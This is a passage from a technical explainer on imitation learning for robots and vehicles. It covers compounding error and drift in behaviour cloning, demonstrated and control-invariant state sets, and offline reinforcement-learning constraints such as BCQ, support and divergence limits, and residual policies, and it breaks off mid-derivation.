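# Keeping an imitation-learned policy close to demonstrated actions and demonstrated states

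## What goes wrong when a cloned policy leaves the states it was trained on?

Imitation learning trains a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software to perform a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Most adults can keep a car in its lane, for example, but few could write down the rule they follow. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a function that maps each recorded situation to the action the expert took there. It takes few resources and often works well. Its best-known weakness is that the recordings don't show what to do in situations the expert never met, and a machine acting on its own tends to reach such situations through small mistakes. Researchers have tried to limit this problem by keeping the machine's actions close to the recorded ones and by keeping the machine within the situations the recordings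 cover.

In control theory and reinforcement learning, a *state* describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a lane-keeping car, this might be the distance from the lane centre, the angle between the car and the road, and the speed. An *action* is the command the agent issues, such as a steering angle. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and a *transition* is the resulting step to the next state. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, such as one point for each second between the lane lines and a large penalty for a crash. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. Reward and value can differ, as when a car heading for a barrier still earns its point for the current second although its state already has a low value.

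Behaviour cloning uses no reward at all. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets it out in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model such as a neural network, choose a loss that measures the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjust the model's parameters until the loss is small. For continuous actions such as steering, the common choice is the squared error, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes in essentially this form:

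$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\pi_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

Here $s_j$ and $a_j$ are a recorded state and the expert's action in it, $M$ is the number of such pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the loss is instead the negative log probability the policy assigns to the expert's choice. The fitted policy is the *cloned policy*. The sum runs only over states the expert visited, so two policies with the same loss may behave quite differently in other states. A one-degree steering error also adds the same amount to the loss on an empty straight as it does beside a barrier.

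### How small mistakes accumulate

Suppose that a car travels at 30 metres per second and that the human driver's recordings never stray more than 20 centimetres from the lane centre. The cloned policy makes a slight error and leaves the car pointing half a degree to the left of the road. The car then moves sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, so within a second it is further from the centre than the driver ever was. The network still outputs a steering angle, but no recorded example supports it. The car may steer back, hold its course, or steer further left. Unless it steers back, the next state is even further from the recorded ones, and the next mistake is likely to be larger. This is called *compounding error*, and the total error can grow faster than in proportion to the length of the drive. The mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets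 in use is called *covariate shift*, and the agent's movement away from the recorded states is called *drift*.

A skilled driver can make the problem worse, because an hour of driving in the centre of the lane contains hardly any examples of how to get back to it.

Fitting the policy more carefully does not remove the initial mistake either. Santana lists possible causes: a network too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, a finite set of recordings, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and delays between command and motion. The expert may also overshoot a turn or hesitate, and the policy then copies the flaw.

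*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a network that steers a car from camera images. The paper reports that training only on data from the human driver is not enough, because the car slowly drifts off the road. To correct this, two extra cameras mounted to the left and right recorded the road as an off-center car would see it, and images of shifted and rotated positions were added to the training data.

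Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, recorded a driver in a Toyota Prius on 29 kilometres of highway-like road and reconstructed recorded traffic situations in a simulator. In the simulator, the cloned policy left its lane after a few seconds. Part of that failure may come from the simulator, since, as the researchers note, a simulated car does not respond exactly like the real one. But a second policy, trained on the same recordings with an added penalty for planned paths that cross the lane boundaries, stayed in its lane in the same reconstruction, so the simulator alone was not enough to make a policy leave its lane.

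Newer architectures still have this problem. Many current robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which take camera images and generate a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) treats covariate shift as the central vulnerability of such policies when they are trained by behaviour cloning. *InfraVLA* (2026), which adapts a large pretrained vision-language-action model to steer a robot with the help of fixed cameras, adds a separate training stage because small errors in prediction or execution can carry the robot into states its demonstrations do not cover. Engineers also use compounding error to justify letting a robot execute several actions before it queries its policy again. They reason that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests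 that explanation experimentally.

### Demonstrated states, safe states and control-invariant sets

An agent has drifted when it leaves the *demonstrated state set*, the states that the demonstrator visits with non-zero probability (in statistics, the support of the demonstrations). A recording holds only a finite sample of these states, and a car whose position varies continuously will practically never return to exactly a recorded one, so any usable definition needs some tolerance. Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, estimate how densely the data cover each region and count a state as familiar if the density there reaches a threshold. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, apply a threshold to pairs of state and action, which is stricter because it also excludes familiar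 states with unusual actions. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the union of small balls around the recorded states.

The threshold or radius is a choice, and a generous one admits states that the data barely cover. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that the policy is right. Kang and colleagues caution that a learned policy may be inaccurate even on familiar inputs, and they use the condition because it is simple and earlier work relied on it.

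Whether a state was demonstrated does not determine whether it is safe. A car half a metre off centre in a wide, empty lane is in no danger, even if no driver ever recorded that position. The more important case is a demonstrated state that is unsafe. The planning text *The region of inevitable collision* describes a robotic vehicle two metres from a large wall at 100 kilometres an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 48 metres to stop. At 20 kilometres an hour it would need 1.9 metres, so it could just stop in time from the same position. Robotics researchers call a state from which a collision follows whatever the agent does an *inevitable collision state*; the definition in *Inevitable collision states* accounts for the motion of both the obstacles and the robot.

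Suppose the training data include a clip of a driver who braked too late, and the clip ends just before the impact. Every frame shows an intact car, and every state in the clip is a demonstrated state. A policy that stays within the demonstrated states and copies this driver perfectly will still crash.

For this reason, *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the demonstrations contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. Whoever supplies the data must ensure this, because the method learns only from safe demonstrations and has no examples of failure to check them against.

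In control theory, a *control-invariant set* is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. Such an action always exists, but a cloned policy may still choose a different one and leave the set. A set is *positively invariant* if the rule that drives the system already keeps it inside, without any such choice of action. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) sets out this distinction in its account of safety for policies learned from demonstrations.

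A set of demonstrated states need not be control-invariant, meaning that an agent that starts in the set may have no way to stay in it. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, taken all over the state space, then small actions are familiar everywhere, but they can hold the system only near the centre. Elsewhere, the agent can take a familiar action in a familiar state and still end up, some steps later, in a state where no action is familiar. If the data come from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, most of the densely covered region is control-invariant. How many of the familiar states an agent can stay within therefore depends on how the demonstrator behaved as well as on the amount of data.

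Control invariance does not imply safety either. A wrecked car stays where it is under every command, so its state alone forms a control-invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that an invariant set is safe when it lies entirely within the limits the designer wants the system to respect. The useful set is therefore a control-invariant one whose states are all both demonstrated and safe. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* aims for such a set by placing the learned set inside balls around the recorded states, and those balls inside the geometrically safe region.

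### The two constraints, and what "projecting a state" can mean

The constraint on actions allows the agent to depart from the cloned policy only by a limited amount. If $\pi_c(s)$ is the cloned action in state $s$, then the action $a$ that the agent takes must satisfy

$$\lVert a-\pi_c(s)\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The actions that meet this condition form the *band*, and $\varepsilon$ is the *band width*. For the car, a band width of two degrees would let another controller adjust the cloned steering angle by up to two degrees either way. The constraint on states requires the next state to lie in the demonstrated state set or, if the agent has already left the set, the agent to return to it. The band alone does not enforce this constraint, because far from the data it is still centred on the cloned action, which may be wrong there.

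The two constraints also differ in how an agent can enforce them. Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. Software can project an action onto the band directly, because an action is only a number until the motors receive it. A state is physical, so editing a variable can't move a car from the hard shoulder to the middle of the lane. When researchers speak of projecting a state, they mean one of three different procedures.

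One remedy is to change the policy's input. Doshi and colleagues work with robot arms and express each object's position relative to the gripper, so that a grasp at one end of the table looks like the same grasp at the other. If an object is further than a distance $\lambda$ from the gripper, they change its position in the input to distance $\lambda$ in the same direction. This suits tasks in which the exact position of a distant object doesn't affect the right action, but if $\lambda$ is too small, the input loses information the policy needs. For the car, measuring position from the lane centre instead of on a map is harmless and makes a new road resemble an old one. But if the input changed an offset of 90 centimetres to a familiar 20, the policy would make a correction meant for 20 centimetres when the car was 90 centimetres from the centre.

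Another procedure changes the action so that the next state is familiar. It needs a model of the transitions to predict where an action leads before the agent takes it. Castañeda and colleagues filter an existing policy's actions, overriding those that would lead to unfamiliar states. Sun and Song adjust a diffusion policy's actions to bring the predicted future state closer to the nearest demonstrated state in the representation space of the policy's own image encoder.

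An agent near or beyond the edge of the demonstrated states can take recovery actions, often over many steps. Ahmed and colleagues give a robot arm a recovery controller that keeps it in positions where its camera can see the goal and its policy can recognise the goal. States do not always become more familiar with each step of a recovery. For example, a car well off centre has to turn towards the centre before its offset can shrink, perhaps at an angle that no recording contains.

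In practice the categories overlap. Sun and Song's method corrects actions by looking ahead, but only when the current state is too far from the nearest demonstrated state. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), which builds on this method, classifies it as recovery during execution.

All three procedures use a fixed set of demonstrations. The older and more common response to drift is to collect more data from the demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), in which the robot runs its current policy, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the robot reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. *InfraVLA* uses a variant in which a supervisor takes over once the robot has left the demonstrated path and drives it back, and only the drive back is added to the training data. Such methods enlarge the set of demonstrated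 states, whereas the constraints try to keep the agent inside the existing set.

Unlike a constraint, new data can teach a policy what to do in states where it had no guidance, but the expert must be available and able to say what to do there. Acerbo and colleagues ruled out DAgger for their human driver. They also chose not to add artificial corrections to a small dataset, because these might distort the driving style they wanted to copy. Sun and Song see a similar conflict in robot manipulation, where precise imitation benefits from clean, consistent demonstrations while robustness requires varied and often clumsy ones.

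## How is a policy held within a band around cloned actions?

At best, a cloned policy performs about as well as its demonstrator. If the recordings also include rewards, an agent can try to do better by choosing the action it predicts will earn the most reward, and the band limits how far that choice may be from the cloned action. Much of the method comes from *offline* (or *batch*) reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try out actions itself.

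Such an agent usually learns an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which is often 0.99. *Q-learning* takes each recorded transition, from state $s$ through action $a$ to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

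$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum runs over every possible action in the next state, including actions that no recording contains.

### Extrapolation error

Suppose a car's recordings contain steering angles between 3 degrees left and 3 degrees right, and in one bend the outcome improves slightly as the driver steers further right. A neural network fitted to these examples may continue the trend and give 20 degrees right the highest value. The maximum over actions then selects 20 degrees, and its inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state, and later for the state before that. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term *extrapolation error* for such unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data do not cover. These estimates can do harm even if they are not too high on average,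 because the maximum favours whichever ones are too high. An agent that could still drive would try 20 degrees, leave the road and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot make that correction because it learns only from the recordings.

To see how much damage this does, Fujimoto and colleagues ran three tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. In the first, new agents trained on a fixed dataset of every transition from a million steps of another agent's training, with strong random noise added to that agent's actions so that the data would cover many situations. In the second, two agents learned side by side from the same growing dataset, but only one of them acted in the simulator. In the third, new agents trained on a fixed dataset of a million transitions from a fully trained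 expert.

In all three cases, the agent that only watched did far worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. They differed in their initial networks and in which one acted, but the gap appeared in every trial. When trained on the expert's data, the watching agent soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others whose values it had overestimated.

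A larger dataset does not necessarily help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a different algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent's returns were negative while its value estimates were enormous, and adding samples did not eliminate the difference.

The error also occurs without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ and nothing otherwise. The data contain the best behaviour, which alternates between $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_0$ in $s_1$. An older method estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded examples of that action in nearby states. With only one example of each action, it gives $a_1$ a value of about 50.3 in both states and $a_0$ a value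 of about 49.7 in both, for $\gamma=0.99$. Each value is correct in the state where the data contain that action, but an agent that picks the action with the higher value will choose $a_1$ in both states and so fail to reproduce the best behaviour.

### How BCQ chooses an action

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is *batch-constrained deep Q-learning*, or BCQ. They want a policy to choose actions close to recorded ones, to reach states for which the data are familiar, and to collect as much reward as possible. They put the closeness of actions first, because without it neither the value estimates nor the predictions about future states are reliable. In each state, BCQ works as follows:

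1. A generative model, trained on the recorded pairs of state and action, proposes $n$ candidate actions. It is a cloned policy that returns random samples instead of a single answer.
2. A second network, the *perturbation network*, shifts each component of each candidate by at most $\Phi$.
3. A value network scores the shifted candidates, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

If $G$ is the generative model and $\xi$ the perturbation network, this amounts to

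$$\hat a_i=a_i+\xi(s,a_i),\quad a_i\sim G(s),\quad i=1,\dots,n,\qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_{\hat a_i}Q(s,\hat a_i).$$

The generative model is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns the state and a random vector into an action. Fujimoto and colleagues clip that vector to a narrow range so that unusual draws don't produce unusual actions, and they generate ten candidate actions. They train the perturbation network to raise the candidates' estimated value by adjusting them within the permitted range.

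BCQ's band has width $\Phi$ and differs in two ways from the simple band in the previous section. Each of the $n$ sampled actions has its own band, so the agent has $n$ small bands to choose from. Each band is also a box, because the limit applies to each component of the action separately. For a robot with 29 joints, a candidate could move by $\Phi$ in every joint at once, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{29}\,\Phi$, or about $5.4\,\Phi$.

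The settings $n$ and $\Phi$ place BCQ between imitation and reinforcement learning. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, the agent executes the single action that the generative model proposes, which is close to behaviour cloning. If $\Phi$ spans the whole range of possible actions and $n$ grows without limit, the agent maximises the value estimate over all actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, and extrapolation error returns. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, remove the perturbation network, so that only $n$ varies. They prove, for finite problems, that as $n$ grows, the value moves from that of the cloned policy to that of the best policy that uses only actions the cloned policy could produce. The limit is ordinary Q-learning only if the cloned policy gives every action some probability. In practice a very large $n$ is still risky, because the generative model is imperfect and more draws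 make it more likely to propose an action that the demonstrator would never have taken.

The perturbation limit concerns only actions. To discourage unfamiliar next states, Fujimoto and colleagues train two value networks, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and move both towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_i\Big[0.75\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\hat a_i)+0.25\max_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',\hat a_i)\Big].$$

The networks start from different random parameters. Training brings their estimates closer together where data are plentiful, but the estimates tend to differ where data are scarce. Suppose both networks value the best action in one state at 10, while in another state one network values the best action at 6 and the other at 14. The average is 10 in both states, but the bracketed term is 10 for the first and 8 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer actions that lead to the first.

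This is a fairly weak way of keeping an agent among demonstrated states. It fails where both networks make the same mistake. It also covers only recorded states because, as Ghasemipour and colleagues point out, offline training never evaluates the policy or the value function on states outside the dataset. The penalty can steer the agent away from states that are rare in the data, but it gives no training signal about states that are absent. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested disagreement as a substitute for the generative model. They trained a policy on expert data to choose the actions on which four or ten value networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy did not stay with the expert's actions.

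With the full method, value estimates remained stable in all the Hopper tests. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the data-gathering policy in every task, and it used the same parameters each time. Plain cloning did better only when the data came from an expert that acted without noise. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 30 percent of the time and added noise to its remaining actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this demonstrator, while cloning and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly. With slightly different parameters, however, some BCQ runs on one robot became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect this happened because the generative model had produced actions unlike the recorded ones.

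Programs had generated all of these datasets. Results were less favourable with human demonstrations in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which compared six learning methods on simulated robot arms. On machine-generated data for lifting a cube, BCQ succeeded in 91 percent of attempts and plain cloning in 65 percent. On data from one experienced human operator fitting a square nut onto a rod, BCQ succeeded in 50 percent and cloning in 79 percent. With data from six operators of mixed skill, the figures were 14 and 53 percent. BCQ matched cloning only on the easiest human-demonstrated task, where both methods always succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues do not settle on a cause, though they note that people, unlike most programs, act on what happened earlier as well as on what they currently see. The agents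 also received a reward only for completing the task, which gives a value network little to learn from. An agent that departs from human demonstrations because of a learned value estimate can therefore end up worse than one that simply copies them.

### What the BCQ theorems cover

Fujimoto and colleagues' proofs apply to a simpler algorithm, for problems with finitely many states and actions. It keeps a table of values instead of a network and restricts the maximum to recorded pairs:

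$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ is the step size. A policy is *batch-constrained* if every state-action pair it reaches is in $\mathcal B$.

Learning from a dataset amounts to learning in a substitute world, where each recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the data. By one theorem, a policy's estimated value is correct for every reward function if and only if the substitute world and the real one give the same chances of each next state for all the state-action pairs the policy reaches. In a deterministic problem, an action always has the same result, so one recording of a pair is enough, and the values are exact if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists whenever the starting state is in the data and the data are *coherent*,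 meaning that each recorded next state either ends the task or has a recorded action of its own. Data made up of complete recordings are coherent.

The algorithm has also been proven to find the best of all batch-constrained policies under these conditions, given enough updates and a suitably shrinking step size. That policy can do better than every individual recording. Suppose one driver takes two minutes to reach a junction and five more to reach the destination, and another takes four minutes to reach the same junction and three more to reach the destination. Both journeys last seven minutes, but a policy that follows the first driver to the junction and the second driver from there takes only five.

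Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the resulting policy is at least as good as the policy that gathered the data, from any state in the data. However, the theorem compares only batch-constrained policies. If the data-gathering policy chooses actions at random and one of its rare, excellent actions is missing from the data, that policy could have a higher average reward than any policy the algorithm can find. The conclusion holds when the data contain every state-action pair that the data-gathering policy can reach.

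If chance affects what an action does, staying within the data no longer makes the values exact, and exact values may require infinitely many recordings. Suppose a manoeuvre ends in a skid one time in ten and appears three times in the data. There is a 73 percent chance that none of the three recordings shows a skid, in which case the algorithm treats the manoeuvre as harmless.

In continuous problems, exact states almost never recur, so hardly any policy would be batch-constrained in the literal sense. BCQ uses a learned generative model instead of checking whether a state-action pair appears in the data, and the theorems do not extend to that step. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) derives guarantees for more general problems by estimating the density of the data at each state-action pair and filtering out pairs where it is low. Its analysis has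 to account for errors in the density estimate and for the probability that a policy will reach pairs with too little data during an episode.

The guarantees also do not cover an agent that starts in or has drifted to a state outside the data. They compare total reward, so they imply safety only as far as the reward function penalises harm.

### Distance, divergence and support

"Close to the demonstrations" can mean that a policy's actions lie near the cloned action, that it chooses each action about as often as the demonstrator did, or only that the demonstrator might have chosen the same actions. Suppose a car has an obstacle directly ahead. In 75 percent of the recordings the driver steers about 10 degrees left, and in the other 25 percent about 10 degrees right, with a spread of about a degree around each. Both manoeuvres clear the obstacle, but passing on the right is better because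 the road beyond is clearer.

A limit on *distance* works badly if it is centred on a poor action. A policy cloned with squared error learns the average action, 5 degrees left, which nobody chose and which may well lead to hitting the obstacle. A band width of 2 degrees permits anything from 3 to 7 degrees left, so the agent can't reach either demonstrated manoeuvre. Widening the band to 15 degrees would include the right-hand manoeuvre, but also driving straight ahead. BCQ avoids this problem by placing a narrow band around each sampled action. Ten samples have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one steer to the right.

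A limit on *divergence* compares probabilities. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the data-gathering policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, which in practice a cloned model has to estimate. The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

If we treat each manoeuvre as a single action, always steering left gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.75)\approx0.29$ and always steering right gives $\log(1/0.25)\approx1.39$. Under a limit of 0.3, the agent may steer left every time but right at most about 62 percent of the time, however much better the right side is. The limit does exclude driving straight ahead, since ever taking an action with $\beta=0$ makes the divergence infinite. Many algorithms subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward instead of setting a limit,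 which also discourages rare actions.

A *support constraint* forbids only what the demonstrator would practically never do:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad\beta(a\mid s)<\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small threshold. Both manoeuvres pass, everything between them fails, and the agent may steer right every time. When actions come from a fixed list, this is easy to implement. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapt BCQ to video games by dividing each action's cloned probability by that of the likeliest action and forbidding actions whose ratio is below 0.3. If three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.17, so the agent chooses between the first two by value. On nine Atari games, with data from a single half-trained player, this version of BCQ beat every other offline method they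 tested. In most games, though, it only equalled that player without its random moves, and they describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

Kumar and colleagues give the main argument for support over divergence. If the demonstrator acts almost at random, a policy that has to match its distribution also acts almost at random, even when the data contain everything needed to learn a good policy. Their analysis bounds how far the learned policy's value can fall below the best possible one. In simplified form, for a set $\Pi$ of permitted policies,

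$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\delta\;+\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,L(\Pi).$$

$C(\Pi)$ measures how much more often the permitted policies could visit certain states than the data do, $\delta$ is the average error in a single value update, and $L(\Pi)$ is the loss per step from excluding better policies. A looser constraint lowers $L$ and raises $C$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100, so small value errors can outweigh the loss from a fairly strict constraint. Both are worst-case figures, too large to predict how much a real robot will lose.

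Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, only approximates the support constraint, because $\beta$ is unknown when actions are continuous. It limits the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure that compares a few actions from the data with a few from the policy. Kumar and colleagues found in numerical simulations that, with few samples, this measure depends mainly on whether the two sets of actions cover the same range. In their experiments on data from a half-trained policy, BEAR outperformed BCQ, which often did no better than cloning. Replacing the discrepancy limit with a KL limit made BEAR worse on these data, though the KL version did well in some other cases, such as on data from an optimal policy.

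The practical advantage of a support constraint is less certain than the theoretical one. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the case for using the sampled discrepancy as a support constraint is largely empirical, and reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the argument that matching the support excludes unfamiliar actions without copying the demonstrator's poor ones. This helps only if the agent can tell which demonstrated actions are poor. When the data come from a competent person and the value estimates are unreliable, how often an action appears is useful evidence of its quality, and a support constraint discards that evidence.

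Kumar and colleagues class BCQ as implicitly matching the distribution, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues treat BCQ without its perturbation network as a pure support method. The number of candidate actions BCQ samples largely explains the difference. An action with a 1 percent probability has about a 10 percent chance of appearing among ten samples and a 99.996 percent chance among a thousand. With few candidates, BCQ favours common actions much as a divergence penalty does.

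### One formula for several constraints

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, show that a single parameter can connect a support constraint, a KL penalty and a weighted form of behaviour cloning. They look for a policy that has high value, retains some randomness and, on average, chooses actions that the data-gathering policy considers likely. The solution is

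$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/T\big)\;\beta(a\mid s)^{\lambda/T}.$$

$T$ is a temperature that sets how much randomness the policy keeps, and $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrator's probabilities count. Suppose that steering right past the obstacle has a value exactly $T$ higher than steering left. The demonstrator went right 25 percent of the time, and the formula gives:

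| $\lambda$ | Constraint that results | Probability of steering right |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | support constraint | 73% |
| $T$ | KL penalty | 48% |
| $3T$ | between KL penalty and weighted cloning | 9% |

At $\lambda=0$ the demonstrator's preference for the left has no effect, and only the randomness keeps the agent from always steering right. At $\lambda=3T$ the agent steers right less often than the demonstrator did. A large $\lambda$ makes the agent concentrate on the demonstrator's most common action rather than reproduce the demonstrator's mixture of actions.

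When $\lambda=0$, the formula alone doesn't rule out any action with a positive probability, however small, because $\beta^0=1$. Han and colleagues constrain the policy by fitting it only to recorded actions. At $\lambda=0$, they divide each action's weight by its probability so that common actions gain no advantage from appearing more often. A neural network fitted this way can still assign some probability to actions between the recorded ones.

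If the model of $\beta$ is a bell curve of fixed width around the cloned action, its log probability falls with the squared distance from that action. A limit on average log probability then becomes a limit on average squared distance, even though distance is not one of the three families. This limit is looser than the band, which applies in every state, because the agent may stray far in a few states if it stays close in the others. Han and colleagues chose the average because a separate condition for every state would be impractical.

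Their algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the policy's actions are less likely under $\beta$ than a level set by the designer and lowering it when they are more likely. On a standard collection of simulated walking tasks, it scored a total of 803 points, against 798 for the next best method and 602 for BCQ. Two methods based on diffusion models did better on a set of maze tasks. Its lead was larger on a benchmark modelled on industrial and medical control, at 512 points against 449.

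Any constraint based on $\beta$ also depends on how well a model estimates $\beta$. Han and colleagues compared a simple bell-curve model with a variational autoencoder of the kind that BCQ uses. The autoencoder led to markedly worse results on two of nine datasets. When they added noise to recorded actions from one of these two datasets, the autoencoder gave the altered actions too high a probability, so the constraint allowed actions it was meant to exclude.

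### Corrections on top of a frozen policy

Much recent robotics work uses a simpler construction. Engineers train a policy by behaviour cloning, freeze it, and then train a smaller *residual policy*, whose output they add to the frozen policy's. BCQ's earlier perturbation network is related, as Fujimoto and colleagues note, but it learns offline, whereas most residual policies learn while the robot practises. Practice exposes actions whose value was overestimated, because the robot tries them and they fail.

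Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained such a policy on a physical humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. At each step $t$, their method, ResFiT, computes

$$a_t=a_t^{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{res}}\big(s_t,a_t^{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $a_t^{\text{base}}$ is the cloned action. If the designer limits the size of the correction to $\varepsilon$, the sum lies within the band automatically and needs no projection. *Res-HIL* (2026) names an earlier method, Policy Decorator, that bounds its corrections explicitly. Ankile and colleagues also cite control over the size of the correction as a source of stability, especially early in training.

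The cloned policy plans a sequence of actions at once. For the robot, each plan contains 870 numbers, too many for reinforcement learning to adjust efficiently. The residual policy corrects only the 29 numbers of the current step, and it can respond to what has happened since the cloned policy made its plan. Training changes the residual policy, a group of value networks and the network that processes camera images, but not the cloned policy. At first, the robot executes cloned actions with small random changes to give the value networks varied experience. After that, each training batch draws half its transitions from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts. The only reward is 1 for completing the task.

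Ankile and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with the physical robot. In the first, the robot picked up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The cloned policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects and succeeded with this one in 14 percent of attempts. It failed mostly because the hand hovered or missed. After 134 practice attempts, about 15 minutes of robot movement, the combined policy succeeded in 64 percent. In the second task, one hand passed a soft package to the other. The success rate rose from 23 to 64 percent after 343 practice attempts, or 76 minutes. They compared the policies from the same starting arrangements without telling the evaluator which was which, so the evaluator's expectations are unlikely to explain the gains.

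The frozen policy also made practice gentler. Policies that Ankile and colleagues trained without one became faster but more aggressive, and unsuitable for a real robot. For safety, they also gave the robot force limits and a check against collisions with itself, and had a person reset the scene and judge each attempt. A residual policy can adjust the cloned policy's strategy, for example by closing the hand a little earlier, but Ankile and colleagues report that it cannot discover a fundamentally different way to do the task.

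How much a robot can improve also depends on what the correction changes. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) compares two residual policies on the same frozen vision-language-action model. One adds its correction directly to the joint positions. The other adds it to an internal code, which a frozen decoder trained on recorded hand motion turns into joint positions. When turning a marker in the hand, the frozen model succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, the joint-level correction left it at 50, and the correction to the code raised it to 100. For passing the marker between hands, the figures were 70, 80 and 100 percent. This is probably because a joint-level correction can move each finger independently into positions that no hand in the data took, whereas the decoder tends to produce coordinated movements. A small change in joint angles is therefore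 not always a small departure from the demonstrations.

Residual policies usually have to find useful corrections by trial and error. *Res-HIL* and *HiL-ResRL* (2026) add a person who can intervene during practice. In *Res-HIL*, the person supplies corrective actions in the states where the cloned policy fails.

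## Why can a policy stay inside the band and still go wrong?

The band limits each action separately, so small departures can add up over many steps. A car can steer within two degrees of the cloned angle at every step and still end up in a ditch. The cloned action at the centre of the band may itself be wrong, and an agent that searches hard for reward may find harmful behaviour that the limit allows.

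### How the loss grows with the length of the task

Suppose an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right, and at each step has a probability $p$ of choosing differently from the demonstrator. The chance that it differs at least once in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p)^T$. A policy that agrees with the demonstrator 99 percent of the time ($p=0.01$) therefore has a 63 percent chance of differing at least once in 100 steps.

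Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy chooses differently from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator reaches at step $t$. Until the first difference, the agent has taken the same actions as the demonstrator and is still in demonstrated states, so the chance that the first difference comes at step $t$ is at most $p_t$. Nothing is known about the policy after that, so assume that it loses every remaining point, which is at most $T$ points. Adding up the steps gives

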